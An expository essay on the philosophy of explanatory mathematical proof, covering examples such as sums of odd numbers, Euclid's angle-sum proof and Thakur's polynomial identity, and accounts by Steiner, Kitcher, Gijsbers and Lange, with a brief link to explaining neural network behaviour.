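# Explanatory Proofs, Mathematical Coincidence and Plausible Reasoning, and What They Imply for Explaining Neural Networks

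## What separates explaining a theorem from proving it?

An explanatory proof shows why its theorem holds as well as that it holds. Mathematicians and philosophers contrast such proofs with others that are just as valid but leave the reason obscure, and philosophers disagree about what the difference comes to. A standard example needs only school arithmetic. Add the odd numbers one after another, starting from 1, and the running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, all of them squares. The general statement is that

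1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

for every whole number n from 1 upwards.

*Explanation in Mathematics*, D'Alessandro's survey of the philosophical literature, proves twice that the first n odd numbers add up to n². One proof uses induction, a standard way to prove a statement about all whole numbers. An induction proof shows that the statement holds for the smallest of them, and that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Here the smallest case is 1 = 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the first n + 1 odd numbers add up to (n + 1)².

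The other proof uses dots. A single dot is a square of side 1. Adding three dots in an L along two of its sides makes a square of side 2, and adding an L of five more makes a square of side 3. Enlarging a square of side n this way takes n dots along one side, n along the other and one in the corner, for a total of 2n + 1, which is the next odd number. So adding the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, always gives a square.

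Both arguments prove the same theorem for every n. D'Alessandro objects that the induction moves symbols around until they take the right form, which gives no clue why sums of odd numbers should be related to squares. The dots do give a clue, because they show that adding the next odd number of dots to a square makes the next square. The induction also requires someone to guess the formula n² first, whereas a person laying out dots would find it along the way.

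One may suspect that this is a difference in vividness and nothing else. The line n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)² is the L-shaped border written in symbols, and a reader who sees it that way already has the dot proof in hand. But the same contrast turns up where there is no picture. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes the theorem that a sum of two squares times a sum of two squares is again a sum of two squares. (5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product 65 is 8² + 1².) One proof multiplies everything out and arrives at

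(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²,

which anyone can check and which, in Avigad's judgment, leaves the result mysterious. The other proof moves to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with a and b whole and i² = −1. Define the norm of a + bi as (a + bi)(a − bi). This equals a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. Addition and multiplication work the same way for i and −i: replace one by the other all through a correct calculation and it stays correct. It follows in a line or two that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the theorem comes with it. This proof takes more theory than the algebra does, yet Avigad reports that it typically brings an "aha moment" and pleases even experts. A feeling is weak evidence, but it suggests that people are responding to something other than a picture.

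### Valid proofs that do not explain

A theorem is a mathematical statement that has a proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* gives the usual description of a proof as a sequence of logical deductions from axioms, so that if the axioms are true and every step is valid, the theorem is true. Logicians also have a stricter notion, the formal proof, in which each line is a formula that is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. Published proofs rarely look like that, though many mathematicians hold that with enough patience one could translate any good proof into that form. For example, the ordinary proof that a group (a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like multiplication) has only one neutral element takes a single short line, while the formal proof takes about thirty. Critics of the formal ideal say that this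 translation loses explanatory value, among other things.

A verifying proof establishes its theorem without showing why the theorem holds. The explanandum is the fact to be explained, which in the dots example was that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². Perhaps the least disputed verifying proofs are long proofs by exhaustion, which check each of finitely many cases separately. For example, one could prove the odd-number theorem for n up to 100 by doing the hundred sums. D'Alessandro compares this kind of proof to explaining why metals conduct electricity by pointing out that gold, silver and copper do. Even a complete list can omit what the cases have in common. The known proofs of the four-color theorem, about coloring maps, have this form, and some mathematicians still hope for a better one.

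Philosophers disagree about whether inductive proofs explain, so the verdict on the odd numbers is less secure than it looks. Kitcher and Brown, both reviewed by D'Alessandro, hold that they typically do. Brown's reason is that the step from n to n + 1 characterizes the natural numbers better than anything else does. Marc Lange argues that no inductive proof explains. He notes that an induction can start at 5 instead of 1 and work upwards and downwards from there. If the ordinary version explains, then the case n = 1 helps to explain the case n = 5. But on his view the version from 5 differs only in where it starts, so it would explain too, and n = 5 would help to explain n = 1, which would make the explanation circular. Alan Baker replied that the version from 5 also needs two separate arguments, one in each direction, and may explain less for that reason. This seems enough to block Lange's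 conclusion, though it gives no positive reason to think that ordinary induction explains.

It is also unclear how sharply explanatory proofs differ from other proofs. Dutilh Novaes, in *The beauty (?) of mathematical proofs*, asks whether being explanatory is only a matter of degree, or varies with context. She names Resnik and Kushner (1987) among the few who doubt that there is a meaningful distinction at all. The odd-number example still works if the difference is one of degree, since it only requires ranking two proofs.

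In all these cases, both the explanation and the fact it explains belong to mathematics. Mathematics can also help to explain physical facts, which philosophers treat as a separate subject. Their favorite example is the periodical cicada, whose life cycle lasts 13 or 17 years depending on the species. Both numbers are prime, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), one proposed explanation is that a prime cycle helps the insects avoid predators and competition for food. This explains a fact about insects, and much of the explanation relies on natural selection. The subject also has its own disputes, such as whether these explanations give a reason to believe that numbers exist.

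### Aristotle, Bolzano, Steiner

The distinction between proving and explaining goes back at least to Aristotle, who in *Posterior Analytics* separates understanding a fact from understanding the reason why. His example is the planets. The planets do not twinkle, and what does not twinkle is near, so the planets are near. This argument is sound, but it is only a demonstration of the fact, since the lack of twinkling is not what makes the planets near. The reverse argument, from their being near to their not twinkling, is a demonstration of the reasoned fact. Aristotle's two arguments have different conclusions, so they are not exactly parallel to the two proofs about odd numbers. He thought that mathematics contained demonstrations of the reasoned fact, and later writers disputed this from antiquity through the Renaissance. In the nineteenth century Bernard Bolzano made the question central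 to the philosophy of mathematics with a theory of how some truths ground others. The debate among present-day analytic philosophers goes back to a 1978 paper by Mark Steiner, who proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a property that singles out the objects it is about.

### Does the distinction guide research?

An episode from 2015 suggests that the difference between explaining a theorem and proving it has some effect on which problems mathematicians take up, and so is not only a matter of taste in finished proofs. The Polymath projects are open online collaborations on mathematical problems, headed by Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao. In *Polymath proposal*, Tao (2015) proposed a new one on behalf of the number theorist Dinesh Thakur.

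The problem concerns polynomials in t whose coefficients are 0 or 1, with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. Some of them, such as t, t + 1 and t² + t + 1, do not factor into smaller ones, and these irreducible polynomials are the analogue of primes among whole numbers. For each irreducible P, expand 1/(1 + P) in powers of u = 1/t, then add up all the results. The total seemed to be zero. The polynomial t contributes u + u² + u³ + …, t + 1 contributes u, and t² + t + 1 contributes u² + u³ + …, so every power of u appears twice and these three contributions cancel. The u³ terms from the two cubic polynomials also cancel, but the cubics leave a u⁴, which the polynomials of degree 4 cancel. Higher degrees keep adding terms that still higher ones have to cancel. A computation up to degree 37, helped by a little theory, showed that the total contains no power of u below the 42nd.

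This was odd because mathematicians expect primes to be irregular. Thakur (2015), in *Surprising Symmetries in Distribution of Prime Polynomials*, noted that the terms do not cancel degree by degree, so contributions from different degrees had to offset one another in some complicated way. In his post, Tao asked people to investigate and to supply "a theoretical explanation". Two days later, David Speyer posted a proof in the comments that is short enough to follow in outline.

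1. Start with all nonzero polynomials instead of the irreducible ones. A known product formula, a relative of Euler's product for the sine function, gives a power series in a variable z that contains only the powers z, z², z⁴, z⁸ and so on. The coefficient of z³ is therefore zero. But that coefficient is also the sum of 1/(AB) over all pairs of different nonzero polynomials A and B, so this sum is zero.
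2. Pull the greatest common divisor out of each pair. The sum splits into two factors, one of which is the sum of 1/D² over all nonzero D. That factor is not zero, so the other one must be, and it is the sum of 1/(AB) over the pairs with no common factor.
3. Group these pairs by their product F. If F has r different irreducible factors, it comes from 2^(r − 1) pairs. For r of 2 or more this number is even, and since 1 + 1 = 0 every such F drops out. Only powers of a single irreducible polynomial remain.
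4. For each irreducible P, the terms 1/P + 1/P² + 1/P³ + … form a geometric series with sum 1/(P − 1). Where 1 + 1 = 0 this is the same as 1/(1 + P), and Thakur's identity follows.

This account does not require the irreducible polynomials to have any hidden regularity of their own. They are the terms that remain when those counted an even number of times cancel from a sum that vanishes for a known reason. The participants described the result as an explanation. Kalai (2016), in *Explaining Polynomials Identities*, announced it as a success in explaining the identities, and Thakur added a note to his preprint crediting Speyer with a "beautiful explanation". Speyer (2017), in *Some sums over irreducible polynomials*, states the goal of explaining the identities and extends the method from arithmetic with 1 + 1 = 0 to the corresponding arithmetic for any prime.

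The original documents from this episode contain numerical evidence and a conjecture, which doesn't support D'Alessandro's account that Thakur and his collaborators already knew the identity was true and wanted to know why. Thakur allowed that the sum might be very small rather than zero, in the sense that the lowest power of u with a nonzero coefficient is very high. The first proof and the explanation came at the same time, so this case can't show whether the search would have continued after a proof that only verified the identity. Still, before anyone knew the identity was true, Thakur wrote that the pattern called for an explanation whether or not the sum was exactly zero.

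Mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems that have already been proved, and they do so for several reasons. *Motives for Finding Alternative Proofs* lists repairing gaps, removing superfluous or controversial assumptions, extending a theorem's range, and making a proof clearer. Only the last is close to explanation, so the mathematician Fernando Gouvêa, whom D'Alessandro quotes, is too general when he says that mathematicians seek understanding in new proofs because they already know the theorem is true. Gregory Brumfiel's 1979 book on real algebraic geometry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is a stronger case of a mathematician wanting explanation as well as proof. Brumfiel refused to use a class of valid proofs that establish a result for the real numbers and then carry it over to similar number systems by a general theorem of logic. He objected that such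 proofs do not explain the result outside the real numbers.

### Neural networks

The distinction between explaining and proving also applies to neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical operations, and training sets the numbers used in them. Once training stops, those numbers are fixed, so the network is a mathematical function, just as n² is. A network behavior is a statement about the outputs of a fixed trained network over a specified set or distribution of inputs, so it is a mathematical statement that is either true or false. Suppose that a network takes two whole numbers below 100 and always returns the larger. Running it on all 10,000 possible inputs would prove this by exhaustion, but one could still ask why it is true. When a network has too many inputs to check, even a proof may be out of reach.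 The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, has asked whether a network behavior can have an explanation that is not a proof.

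## Does an explanatory proof show what the theorem depends on?

Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles (Proposition I.32 of the *Elements*) needs two extra lines. In a triangle ABC, Euclid extends the side BC past C to a point D and draws a line from C parallel to AB. The parallel divides the exterior angle ACD into two parts, which equal the angles at A and B. The exterior angle and the triangle's angle at C together make a straight line, so the three angles add up to two right angles.

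Proclus, who wrote a commentary on Euclid in the fifth century, accepted the proof as valid but denied that it gives the cause. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he objects that a triangle has this angle sum even if nobody extends its side, so the exterior angle is only a sign of the result. In 1547 Alessandro Piccolomini made the broader claim that no mathematical proofs are causal, and others who took his side, such as Gassendi, supported it with examples from Euclid. Clavius and Barrow tried to show that those examples were causal.

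Proclus was judging the proof by what the result depends on. On a dependence account of explanation (also called externalist or ontic), an explanation reports what a fact objectively depends on. These accounts are modeled on causal explanation. A fire goes out without oxygen but not without nitrogen, so oxygen is part of the reason it burns and nitrogen isn't. In D'Alessandro's restatement of Proclus's complaint, the angle sum does not depend on the exterior angle, because making that angle larger or smaller leaves the sum at 180°.

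That seems right about the exterior angle but too harsh on the proof, which also uses the parallel through C. On a sphere there are no parallels, and the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180°. So Euclid's proof contains something the result depends on, along with an extended side that only helps to show it. To distinguish the two in general, a dependence account has to say what dependence means in mathematics, where there is no causation.

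### Steiner's characterizing properties

Steiner started from the idea that we explain a thing's behavior by deducing it from the thing's nature. But mathematical objects have all their mathematical properties necessarily, so it is hard to say which ones make up a number's nature. He therefore replaced natures with characterizing properties, which are properties that only one object or structure in a family has. On his account, a proof is explanatory if it meets two conditions. First, it must refer to a characterizing property of something in the theorem and visibly depend on that property, so that the theorem fails when another member of the family replaces the object. Second, it must allow deformation, which means that we can substitute the other member, keep the idea of the proof, and see what theorem results.

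The dot proof about odd numbers deforms well. Instead of a single dot, start from two dots side by side, a rectangle of 1 by 2. An L-shaped border along two of its sides takes 4 dots and makes a rectangle of 2 by 3, and the next border takes 6 and makes one of 3 by 4. In general, a border on a rectangle of n by n + 1 takes n + (n + 1) + 1 = 2n + 2 dots, which is the next even number. Therefore

2 + 4 + 6 + … + 2n = n(n + 1),

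and halving both sides gives

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

The proof uses the same idea as before and changes only the shape of the first figure, so one can see how the theorem changes with that shape. If the first figure is a 1 by 3 rectangle, the sum becomes 3 + 5 + 7 + …, and its first n terms total n(n + 2). Longer rectangles give similar sums.

Steiner's own example was a different proof about 1 + 2 + … + n, which Gijsbers (2017) sets out in *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*. If you write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath, each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together make n(n + 1) and each row makes half of that. For the first n odd numbers, each column adds up to 2n instead, and the same steps give n². But someone can follow every line of an induction proof and still have no idea what formula to try for another sum, which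 is why Gijsbers says the induction fails to explain. Steiner's reason was that induction characterizes the set of all natural numbers, which the theorem does not mention. Gijsbers points out that a more formal statement of the theorem would mention it, and surely nobody thinks that this would make the induction explanatory.

Steiner's account has well-known weak points. Steiner never said what counts as a family, and the property in his example is not unique to its object, because many other sequences have columns with a constant sum. Hafner and Mancosu (2005), in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, offered a proof that mathematicians regard as explanatory and that, they claim, the account can't handle. The proof concerns Kummer's test, which can show that an infinite sum of positive terms has a finite total. The test uses a freely chosen auxiliary sequence of positive numbers.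 Hafner and Mancosu argue that because this sequence is arbitrary, it has no characterizing property to vary. Gijsbers replies that it does have one, namely that its terms are all positive from some point on. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … lacks this property, and the test does not work with it. This reply meets the objection as Gijsbers describes it, but it relies on a very broad idea of what characterizes something. Molinini (2012) adds another counterexample, a proof from 1750 that Euler, who wrote it, thought explanatory.

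Michael Resnik and David Kushner made a more general objection in 1987. According to the summary in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* (Weber and Verhoeven, 2002), they argue that every proof answers at least one why-question, namely why its theorem is true. Some proofs answer more why-questions than others, and which questions matter depends on the context. Steiner's proofs are very good at showing why a theorem holds for certain objects and not for others in the same family, but someone with a different question may need a different proof. So on Resnik and Kushner's view, there is no objective line between proofs that explain and proofs that don't.

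Weber and Verhoeven accept that Steiner dealt with only one kind of question, and try to answer it properly. The question has the form: why do objects of class X have property Q, while objects of class Y have property Q′? Their answer is a pair of proofs. The two proofs use the same axioms and earlier theorems and the same rules of logic, but one uses a defining property of X where the other uses a defining property of Y. Their example is the law of cosines, which holds for every triangle:

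c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos C,

where C is the angle between the sides a and b. If C is a right angle, its cosine is 0 and Pythagoras's theorem follows. If C is obtuse, its cosine is negative and c² is greater than a² + b². The two short proofs together explain why right-angled triangles satisfy an equation and obtuse ones an inequality. There is another pair of proofs, which compares the areas of similar figures drawn on the sides, and it explains the contrast too. Taking one proof from each pair does not, even though both are valid and they prove the same two theorems.

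It follows, as Weber and Verhoeven acknowledge, that no proof explains on its own. They add that a reader who finds a single proof explanatory has already thought of its partner. They also consider a second kind of question, why objects of class X have a property Q but not a stronger one. For example, every quadratic equation with real coefficients has two complex solutions, counting repeated ones twice, but it need not have two real ones. They answer this kind of question by pairing a proof with a counterexample, such as x² + 1 = 0. They list several other kinds that they leave for later, so Resnik and Kushner's point about the variety of why-questions still stands. But the repair does show that, once someone has fixed the question, it can be an objective matter whether a pair of proofs answers it.

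### If the mathematical facts had been different

Steiner's test asks what happens to a theorem when something changes, and philosophers of science have a general theory of explanation built on that idea. It analyzes explanation by means of counterfactuals, statements about what would have been the case if something else had been. Applied to mathematics, a fact F explains a fact G if the first of these statements is true and the second is false:

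1. If F had not been the case, G would not have been the case.
2. If G had not been the case, F would not have been the case.

The second condition is meant to give the explanation a direction. For example, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way around.

On the usual theory, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, such a statement is true if the rest of it holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which the "if" part holds. But a mathematical truth holds in every possible world. There is no possible world in which 7 is composite, and so no counterexample to any claim about what would happen if it were. Every such claim therefore counts as true, and both statements above are true for any two mathematical facts. If an explanation requires the second to be false, then no mathematical fact explains any other, and without that requirement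 every mathematical fact explains every other.

One remedy is to admit impossible worlds, in which some necessary truths fail, and to rank these too by how much they resemble ours. *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2020) develops a theory of this kind for explanations of one mathematical fact by another. *Counter Countermathematical Explanations* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) goes through one of its cases. The product of three consecutive positive whole numbers is always divisible by 6, because at least one of them is even and exactly one is divisible by 3. To test whether the evenness matters, take 503, 504 and 505 and suppose that none of them is even, while keeping as much of the rest of mathematics as possible. A product is even only if one of its factors is, so the product of these three would be odd and not divisible by 6. On this theory, then,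 the first conditional is true, and not trivially.

Kasirzadeh objects that one can't change a single mathematical fact without changing others. Since 504 is 252 × 2, if 504 is not even, then 252 × 2 is not even, and it seems to follow that 2 is not divisible by 2. Baron and colleagues had faced this kind of worry before, about physical explanation. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017), they asked what would have happened to the 13-year cicadas if 13 had not been prime. They suggested replacing multiplication with an operation that agrees with it everywhere except that 2 times 6 is 13. Kasirzadeh replies that 2 × 2 × 3 has two values under this operation. Working from the left gives 4 × 3 = 12, and working from the right gives 2 × 6 = 13, so 12 = 13.

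This is a contradiction only if the grouping of factors makes no difference. That is true of ordinary multiplication but not of the new operation, which is consistent without it, so Baron and colleagues were right that no contradiction need follow. But they also claimed that the new operation would preserve the theorems of arithmetic apart from whatever the new factors of 13 disturb, and the change affects much more of arithmetic than the factors of 13. Without the grouping rule, one can't state in the usual way that each number has a single prime factorization. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* makes the related objection that a conditional about such altered numbers is no longer about the natural numbers.

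Kasirzadeh has two further complaints. First, supposing that none of 503, 504 and 505 is even already amounts, or nearly amounts, to supposing that their product is odd, so there are hardly any consequences left to trace. Second, the choice of impossible world looks arbitrary. One could also stop 13 from being prime by taking away a factor, so that only 1 divides it. A 13-year cycle would then avoid predators at least as well as it does now. The only apparent reason to count this world as less similar to ours than one in which 13 gains the factors 2 and 6 is that one already wants a particular answer.

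Marc Lange objects from the other side. He argues that once impossible worlds are allowed, too many conditionals are non-trivially true, and that answering "what if" questions does not coincide with explaining. A simple case seems to support him. Let F be the fact that the first ten odd numbers add up to 100, and let G be the general theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n². If F had failed, G would have failed. If G had failed, F might still have held, because the exception could have been at some other n. So F meets both conditions, but a single sum does not explain the general theorem. A defender can reasonably require that F not be a part or an instance of G, but would then be admitting that the conditionals alone are not enough to identify explanations.

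We can also evaluate the conditionals without worlds, using structural equations, a tool from the study of causation. In the mathematical version, each fact gets a variable, which is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it doesn't, and equations determine the values of some variables from the values of others. To test whether F explains G, we set F to 0 and calculate G. Baron and colleagues used this method in 2017 for mathematical changes with physical effects. It makes the calculation definite, and the backward conditional is automatically false because no equation in the model derives F from G. But whoever wrote the equation chose its direction by judging what depends on what, so the model can't justify that judgment.

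### Changing the object instead

Joachim Frans and Erik Weber, whose account D'Alessandro describes, use imagined interventions on geometrical figures to find out what a theorem depends on. These interventions don't require an impossible world, because a figure can simply be redrawn. Their main example is the Butterfly Theorem. Let M be the midpoint of a chord PQ of a circle, and let AB and CD be two other chords through M. If AD and BC cross PQ at X and Y, then M is also the midpoint of XY.

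The proof they use relies on triangles ADM and CBM having the same shape. If we distort ADM so that the shapes no longer match, the proof fails, and they conclude that the theorem depends on the match. Tilting PQ makes no difference, so the theorem does not depend on the angle of PQ.

The conclusion about the triangles does not follow. When the distortion makes the proof fail, it shows that the proof depends on the matching shapes, but the theorem can hold without them. Stretching the whole drawing in one direction turns the circle into an ellipse. Straight lines stay straight and midpoints stay midpoints, so M is still the midpoint of XY, although the two triangles generally no longer have the same shape. Restricting the theorem to circles does not support the conclusion either. As long as the four points stay on a circle and the chords cross at M, the shapes always match, so we cannot test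 whether the theorem would hold without the match.

Gijsbers has a different worry about this method, which is that an intervention has no definite result until someone says what to hold fixed. For example, an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 has area √3/4. If we lengthen one side to 2 and keep the angles the same, the other sides also become 2 and the area becomes √3. If we instead keep the other sides at 1, the triangle collapses into a line and the area is 0.

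Gijsbers's own theory also changes objects rather than facts. One can't change what the columns of the sum 1 + 2 + … + n add up to, but one can pick another sum. On this theory, explanation requires a recipe for proofs, and Weber and Verhoeven's pairs are not enough. If a sequence of n terms, written forwards and backwards, gives columns that all have the same sum C, its total is nC/2. This recipe covers the whole numbers, the odd numbers and countless other cases, and it shows how the total varies with C. The theory also requires that the varying property make a difference. A valid recipe can prove that each prime number is divisible by 1, but it proves the same of numbers that are not prime, so being prime does not explain why 17 is divisible by 1.

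This removes the impossible suppositions, but it still doesn't give the direction of explanation. A set is countable if one can pair off its members with some or all of the whole numbers. The set of all pairs of whole numbers is countable because one can list the pairs in order of their sums: (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and so on. A mathematician would explain the countability of the pairs from the countability of the numbers, never the reverse, yet there are valid recipes in both directions.

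Gijsbers proposes that the direction of explanation comes from definitions. Countability is defined by reference to the whole numbers, so their own countability is trivial and that of the pairs needs explaining. In a quasi-intervention, we hold the definitions fixed, change one object, and see what else changes as a result. But mathematicians could have defined countability by reference to the pairs, and then the countability of the whole numbers would need explaining instead. Gijsbers accepts this, and argues that causal explanation is no different. The gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and quantity of gas without giving any of them priority. We explain the pressure in a pressure cooker by the heat, although a hammer blow to the side would also raise it, because people heat pressure cookers and don't usually hit them. The comparison seems fair, but if the direction comes from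 people's practice, then a proof that respects it doesn't show an order that exists in the numbers themselves.

### An objective order of truths

Bolzano thought that there was such an order, and that an explanatory proof derives its theorem from the truths that ground it. This order need not match how obvious people find those truths. For example, by the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another is zero somewhere between them. On a graph this looks too obvious to need proof, since an unbroken curve can't get from below a line to above it without crossing. Bolzano sought and found a proof that relied on truths about numbers and functions instead of the picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this proof as a major mathematical result from the search for grounds.

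Gijsbers doubts that every such order is objective, and gives a simple counterexample. Suppose we start with the sequence 1, 5, 28, 3, … and define a second sequence as its running totals, 1, 6, 34, 37, …. The totals keep increasing because all the numbers in the original sequence are positive. If we instead start with 1, 6, 34, 37, … and define the other sequence as the steps from each number to the next, the steps are all positive because the numbers keep increasing. The two sequences are the same in both cases, and only the order of definition has changed. The odd numbers and their running totals, the squares, are related in the same way. A believer in grounds may reply that some truths have an objective order and these do not, but would then need a way to tell which ones do.

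Christopher Pincock gives an account of dependence for proofs that bring in a more abstract kind of object than the theorem is about. He calls the relation between the two kinds of object abstract dependence. His example is Galois theory. A formula using square roots solves any quadratic equation, and similar formulas that also use cube roots solve equations of degree 3 and 4, but there is no such formula for degree 5. Galois theory assigns each equation a group, made up of the ways of rearranging its solutions that preserve all the algebraic relations among them. Solving an equation by taking roots corresponds to reducing this group step by step. The part removed at each step must be commutative, which means roughly that the order of two rearrangements doesn't matter. The groups for the general equations of degree 2, 3 and 4 have 2, 6 and 24 members, and such steps reduce them completely.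 The group for degree 5 has 120 members. One step reduces it to 60, and no further step of this kind is possible.

On Pincock's view, whether an equation has a solution of this kind depends on its group, and the proof explains because it shows this. (D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, holds that Galois's theorems explain here but their proofs do not.) The Gaussian-integer proof about sums of two squares seems to fit the pattern too. The dot proof doesn't, because rows of dots are if anything less abstract than numbers. So abstract dependence can be at most one of several sources of explanation. Abstraction is not enough either, since the proofs in real algebraic geometry that Brumfiel rejected as unexplanatory rest on a very general theorem of logic. Pincock can reply that the results do not depend on that theorem in the right way. In that case the right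 kind of dependence is what makes a proof explanatory, and we would want a test for it that does not rely on already knowing which proofs explain.

Poggiolesi proposes a test: a proof is explanatory if, once it is formalized in a suitable logical system, conceptual complexity rises from its assumptions to the theorem. This is close to Bolzano's idea that grounds are simpler than what rests on them, and the direction of explanation would not depend on who reads the proof. But the test seems to conflict with Pincock's account. The proof about sums of two squares uses the Gaussian integers, while the theorem mentions only ordinary whole numbers. Unless the Gaussian integers are in some sense conceptually simpler, complexity falls, and the test counts against that proof. There may also be several ways to formalize the same proof, in which case one would have to show that they all give the same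 result.

Kuorikoski goes further in the abstract of a talk, arguing that if explaining means tracking objective dependence, there can't be any mathematical explanations. On that view, the supposed ones are either very abstract descriptions of mechanisms or new ways of conceiving the thing in question. Much of the difficulty he sees is in saying what would make the relevant statements about dependence true. The problems with impossible worlds give his argument some support. But one could also take the clear cases, such as the dots, as evidence that "dependence" needs a looser meaning in mathematics than in physics, and Gijsbers's recipes suggest what that meaning might be.

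These accounts differ on what a theorem depends on, but on all of them, finding a proof explanatory does not make it explanatory. Gijsbers comes closest to an exception because he lets the direction of explanation vary with the definitions mathematicians adopt, and he expects a reader to be able to apply the recipe to new cases. But once the definitions are fixed, whether a recipe works and whether the property it uses makes a difference are mathematical questions. A proof could show exactly what its theorem depends on even if it were too long for anyone to follow.

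## Does an explanatory proof unify cases or match a striking feature?

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, thinks that dependence accounts start from what they should derive. His 1989 theory starts from the set of arguments that best organizes everything we accept, and derives claims about dependence from that set. A tower's height explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse, because the best set of arguments derives shadows from heights. On this view, a proof explains only because it belongs to that set.

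### Few patterns, many conclusions

The basic unit of the theory is the argument pattern. Gijsbers's recipe for adding up sequences is a simple one:

1. S is a list of n numbers.
2. If we write S forwards and then backwards underneath, every column adds up to C.
3. Therefore the numbers in S add up to nC/2.

A pattern consists of lines containing dummy letters, such as S, n and C, together with filling instructions and a classification. The filling instructions specify what may replace each letter. The classification identifies which lines are premises, which lines follow from which, and by what rules.

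One pattern is more stringent than another if its conditions are harder to satisfy. Stringency matters because a pattern with no conditions would fit every argument, so saying that all of mathematics follows it would be uninformative. But a pattern so strict that only one argument fits it doesn't connect that argument to any others.

Let K be the set of statements that a community accepts, together with everything that follows from them. A systematization of K is a set of arguments that derive some members of K from others. Kitcher requires that every premise belong to K, that every step be valid, and that nobody use a pattern selectively. If an argument explains the orbit of Mars, the same argument has to be acceptable for Venus. The explanatory store, written E(K), is the systematization that unifies K best. A systematization unifies K better when it reaches more conclusions, uses fewer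 patterns, and uses more stringent ones. Kitcher gives no formula for weighing these factors, and he allows that for some possible K there may be no fact about which systematization is best, though he thinks the comparison is usually clear in actual cases.

One of his mathematical cases concerns groups. By the usual axioms, a group's multiplication is associative (the grouping of factors makes no difference), there is a neutral element, and every element has an inverse. These axioms imply cancellation, meaning that if ab = ac, then b = c, because we can multiply both sides by the inverse of a. For finite groups, we can instead take associativity and cancellation as the axioms and derive the neutral element and inverses. By cancellation, multiplying a by different elements gives different products, so in a finite set these products include every element, including a itself. Hence there is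 an e with ae = a, and this e is the neutral element. Both derivations are valid, but mathematicians choose the first set of axioms and sometimes call the cancellation property less fundamental.

Kitcher's explanation is that the first derivation also works for infinite groups and the second does not. For example, addition on the positive whole numbers is associative and allows cancellation, but it has no neutral element because 0 is not among them. Anyone who started from cancellation would need one pattern for finite groups and another for infinite ones. The direction of explanation therefore comes from how widely each derivation applies, whereas for Gijsbers it came from a definition. It also doesn't require a prior judgment about what depends on what.

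Kitcher treats polynomial equations similarly. To solve a cubic equation ax³ + bx² + cx + d = 0, one substitutes z − b/3a for x, which removes the squared term, and a second substitution turns the result into a quadratic equation in y³. A similar trick works for degree 4. Lagrange thought that these tricks did not show why the equations have such solutions, and he looked for a common structure behind them. Galois later found a single criterion that covers every degree. On Kitcher's account, Galois's theory is explanatory because it replaces several unrelated methods with one pattern.

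The hardest test of the theory so far comes from real algebraic geometry. In a 2008 paper summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hafner and Mancosu applied the theory to three ways of proving theorems about real closed fields. A real closed field is an ordered number system in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. The real numbers are one example. Another is the real algebraic numbers, which are the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients and include √2 but not π. In his book on real closed fields, Brumfiel rejected transferring results from the real numbers to other such fields, in favor of proofs that work the same way for all of them.

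The difference shows up in the intermediate value theorem for polynomials. For the real numbers, one can prove the theorem from the fact that the real line has no gaps. The real algebraic numbers do have gaps, for instance at π, so the theorem must hold there for some other reason. The transfer shows only that it does hold. A uniform proof uses the fact that in any real closed field, a polynomial is a constant times factors of the form x − r and quadratic factors that never change sign. If the polynomial changes sign between two points, one of the factors x − r must change sign there too, so its root r lies between them.

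Kitcher's criterion seems to favor the transfer. The transfer pattern has only three lines (the statement belongs to a certain logical language; it is true of the real numbers; therefore it is true of every real closed field), and it yields a huge number of conclusions. Hafner and Mancosu found that the theory's results for the three methods contradict Brumfiel's judgments. Kitcher could answer that the transfer pattern is not very stringent, since it barely restricts what the statement can be about. But he doesn't say how to weigh stringency against the number of conclusions, so he could get the right answer only by choosing the weights to produce it. Pincock gives a different kind of counterexample, in which mathematicians found an explanatory proof that did not lead to a better systematization.

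Jamie Tappenden is sympathetic to unification but thinks counting patterns is not enough. In a passage that D'Alessandro quotes, Tappenden says we also have to ask whether the patterns are "deep or fruitful or revealing or whatever". That would allow Brumfiel's uniform proofs to count as more explanatory than the transfer. But the account would then depend mostly on what makes a pattern good, and "revealing" is uncomfortably close in meaning to "explanatory".

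In 2021, Joachim Frans defended the more modest claim that unifying results is one way to gain explanatory understanding, and that proofs can contribute to it. His examples include Pythagoras's theorem and the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. The transfer proofs are consistent with this claim, since a proof can unify a great deal and still lack what Brumfiel was looking for, but the claim doesn't specify what that was.

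### Lange's matching features

Kitcher's theory has the odd consequence that we can't tell whether a proof explains without surveying the rest of mathematics. Lange, objecting to Steiner, says we can see a proof's explanatory power in the details of the proof itself, without asking what else the same scheme would prove. *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (Lange 2014) develops an account from proofs that mathematicians have found explanatory. On this account, a theorem often has a striking feature, and a proof explains the theorem by using a feature of the same kind in the setup of the problem. The features Lange discusses most are symmetry, unity and simplicity.

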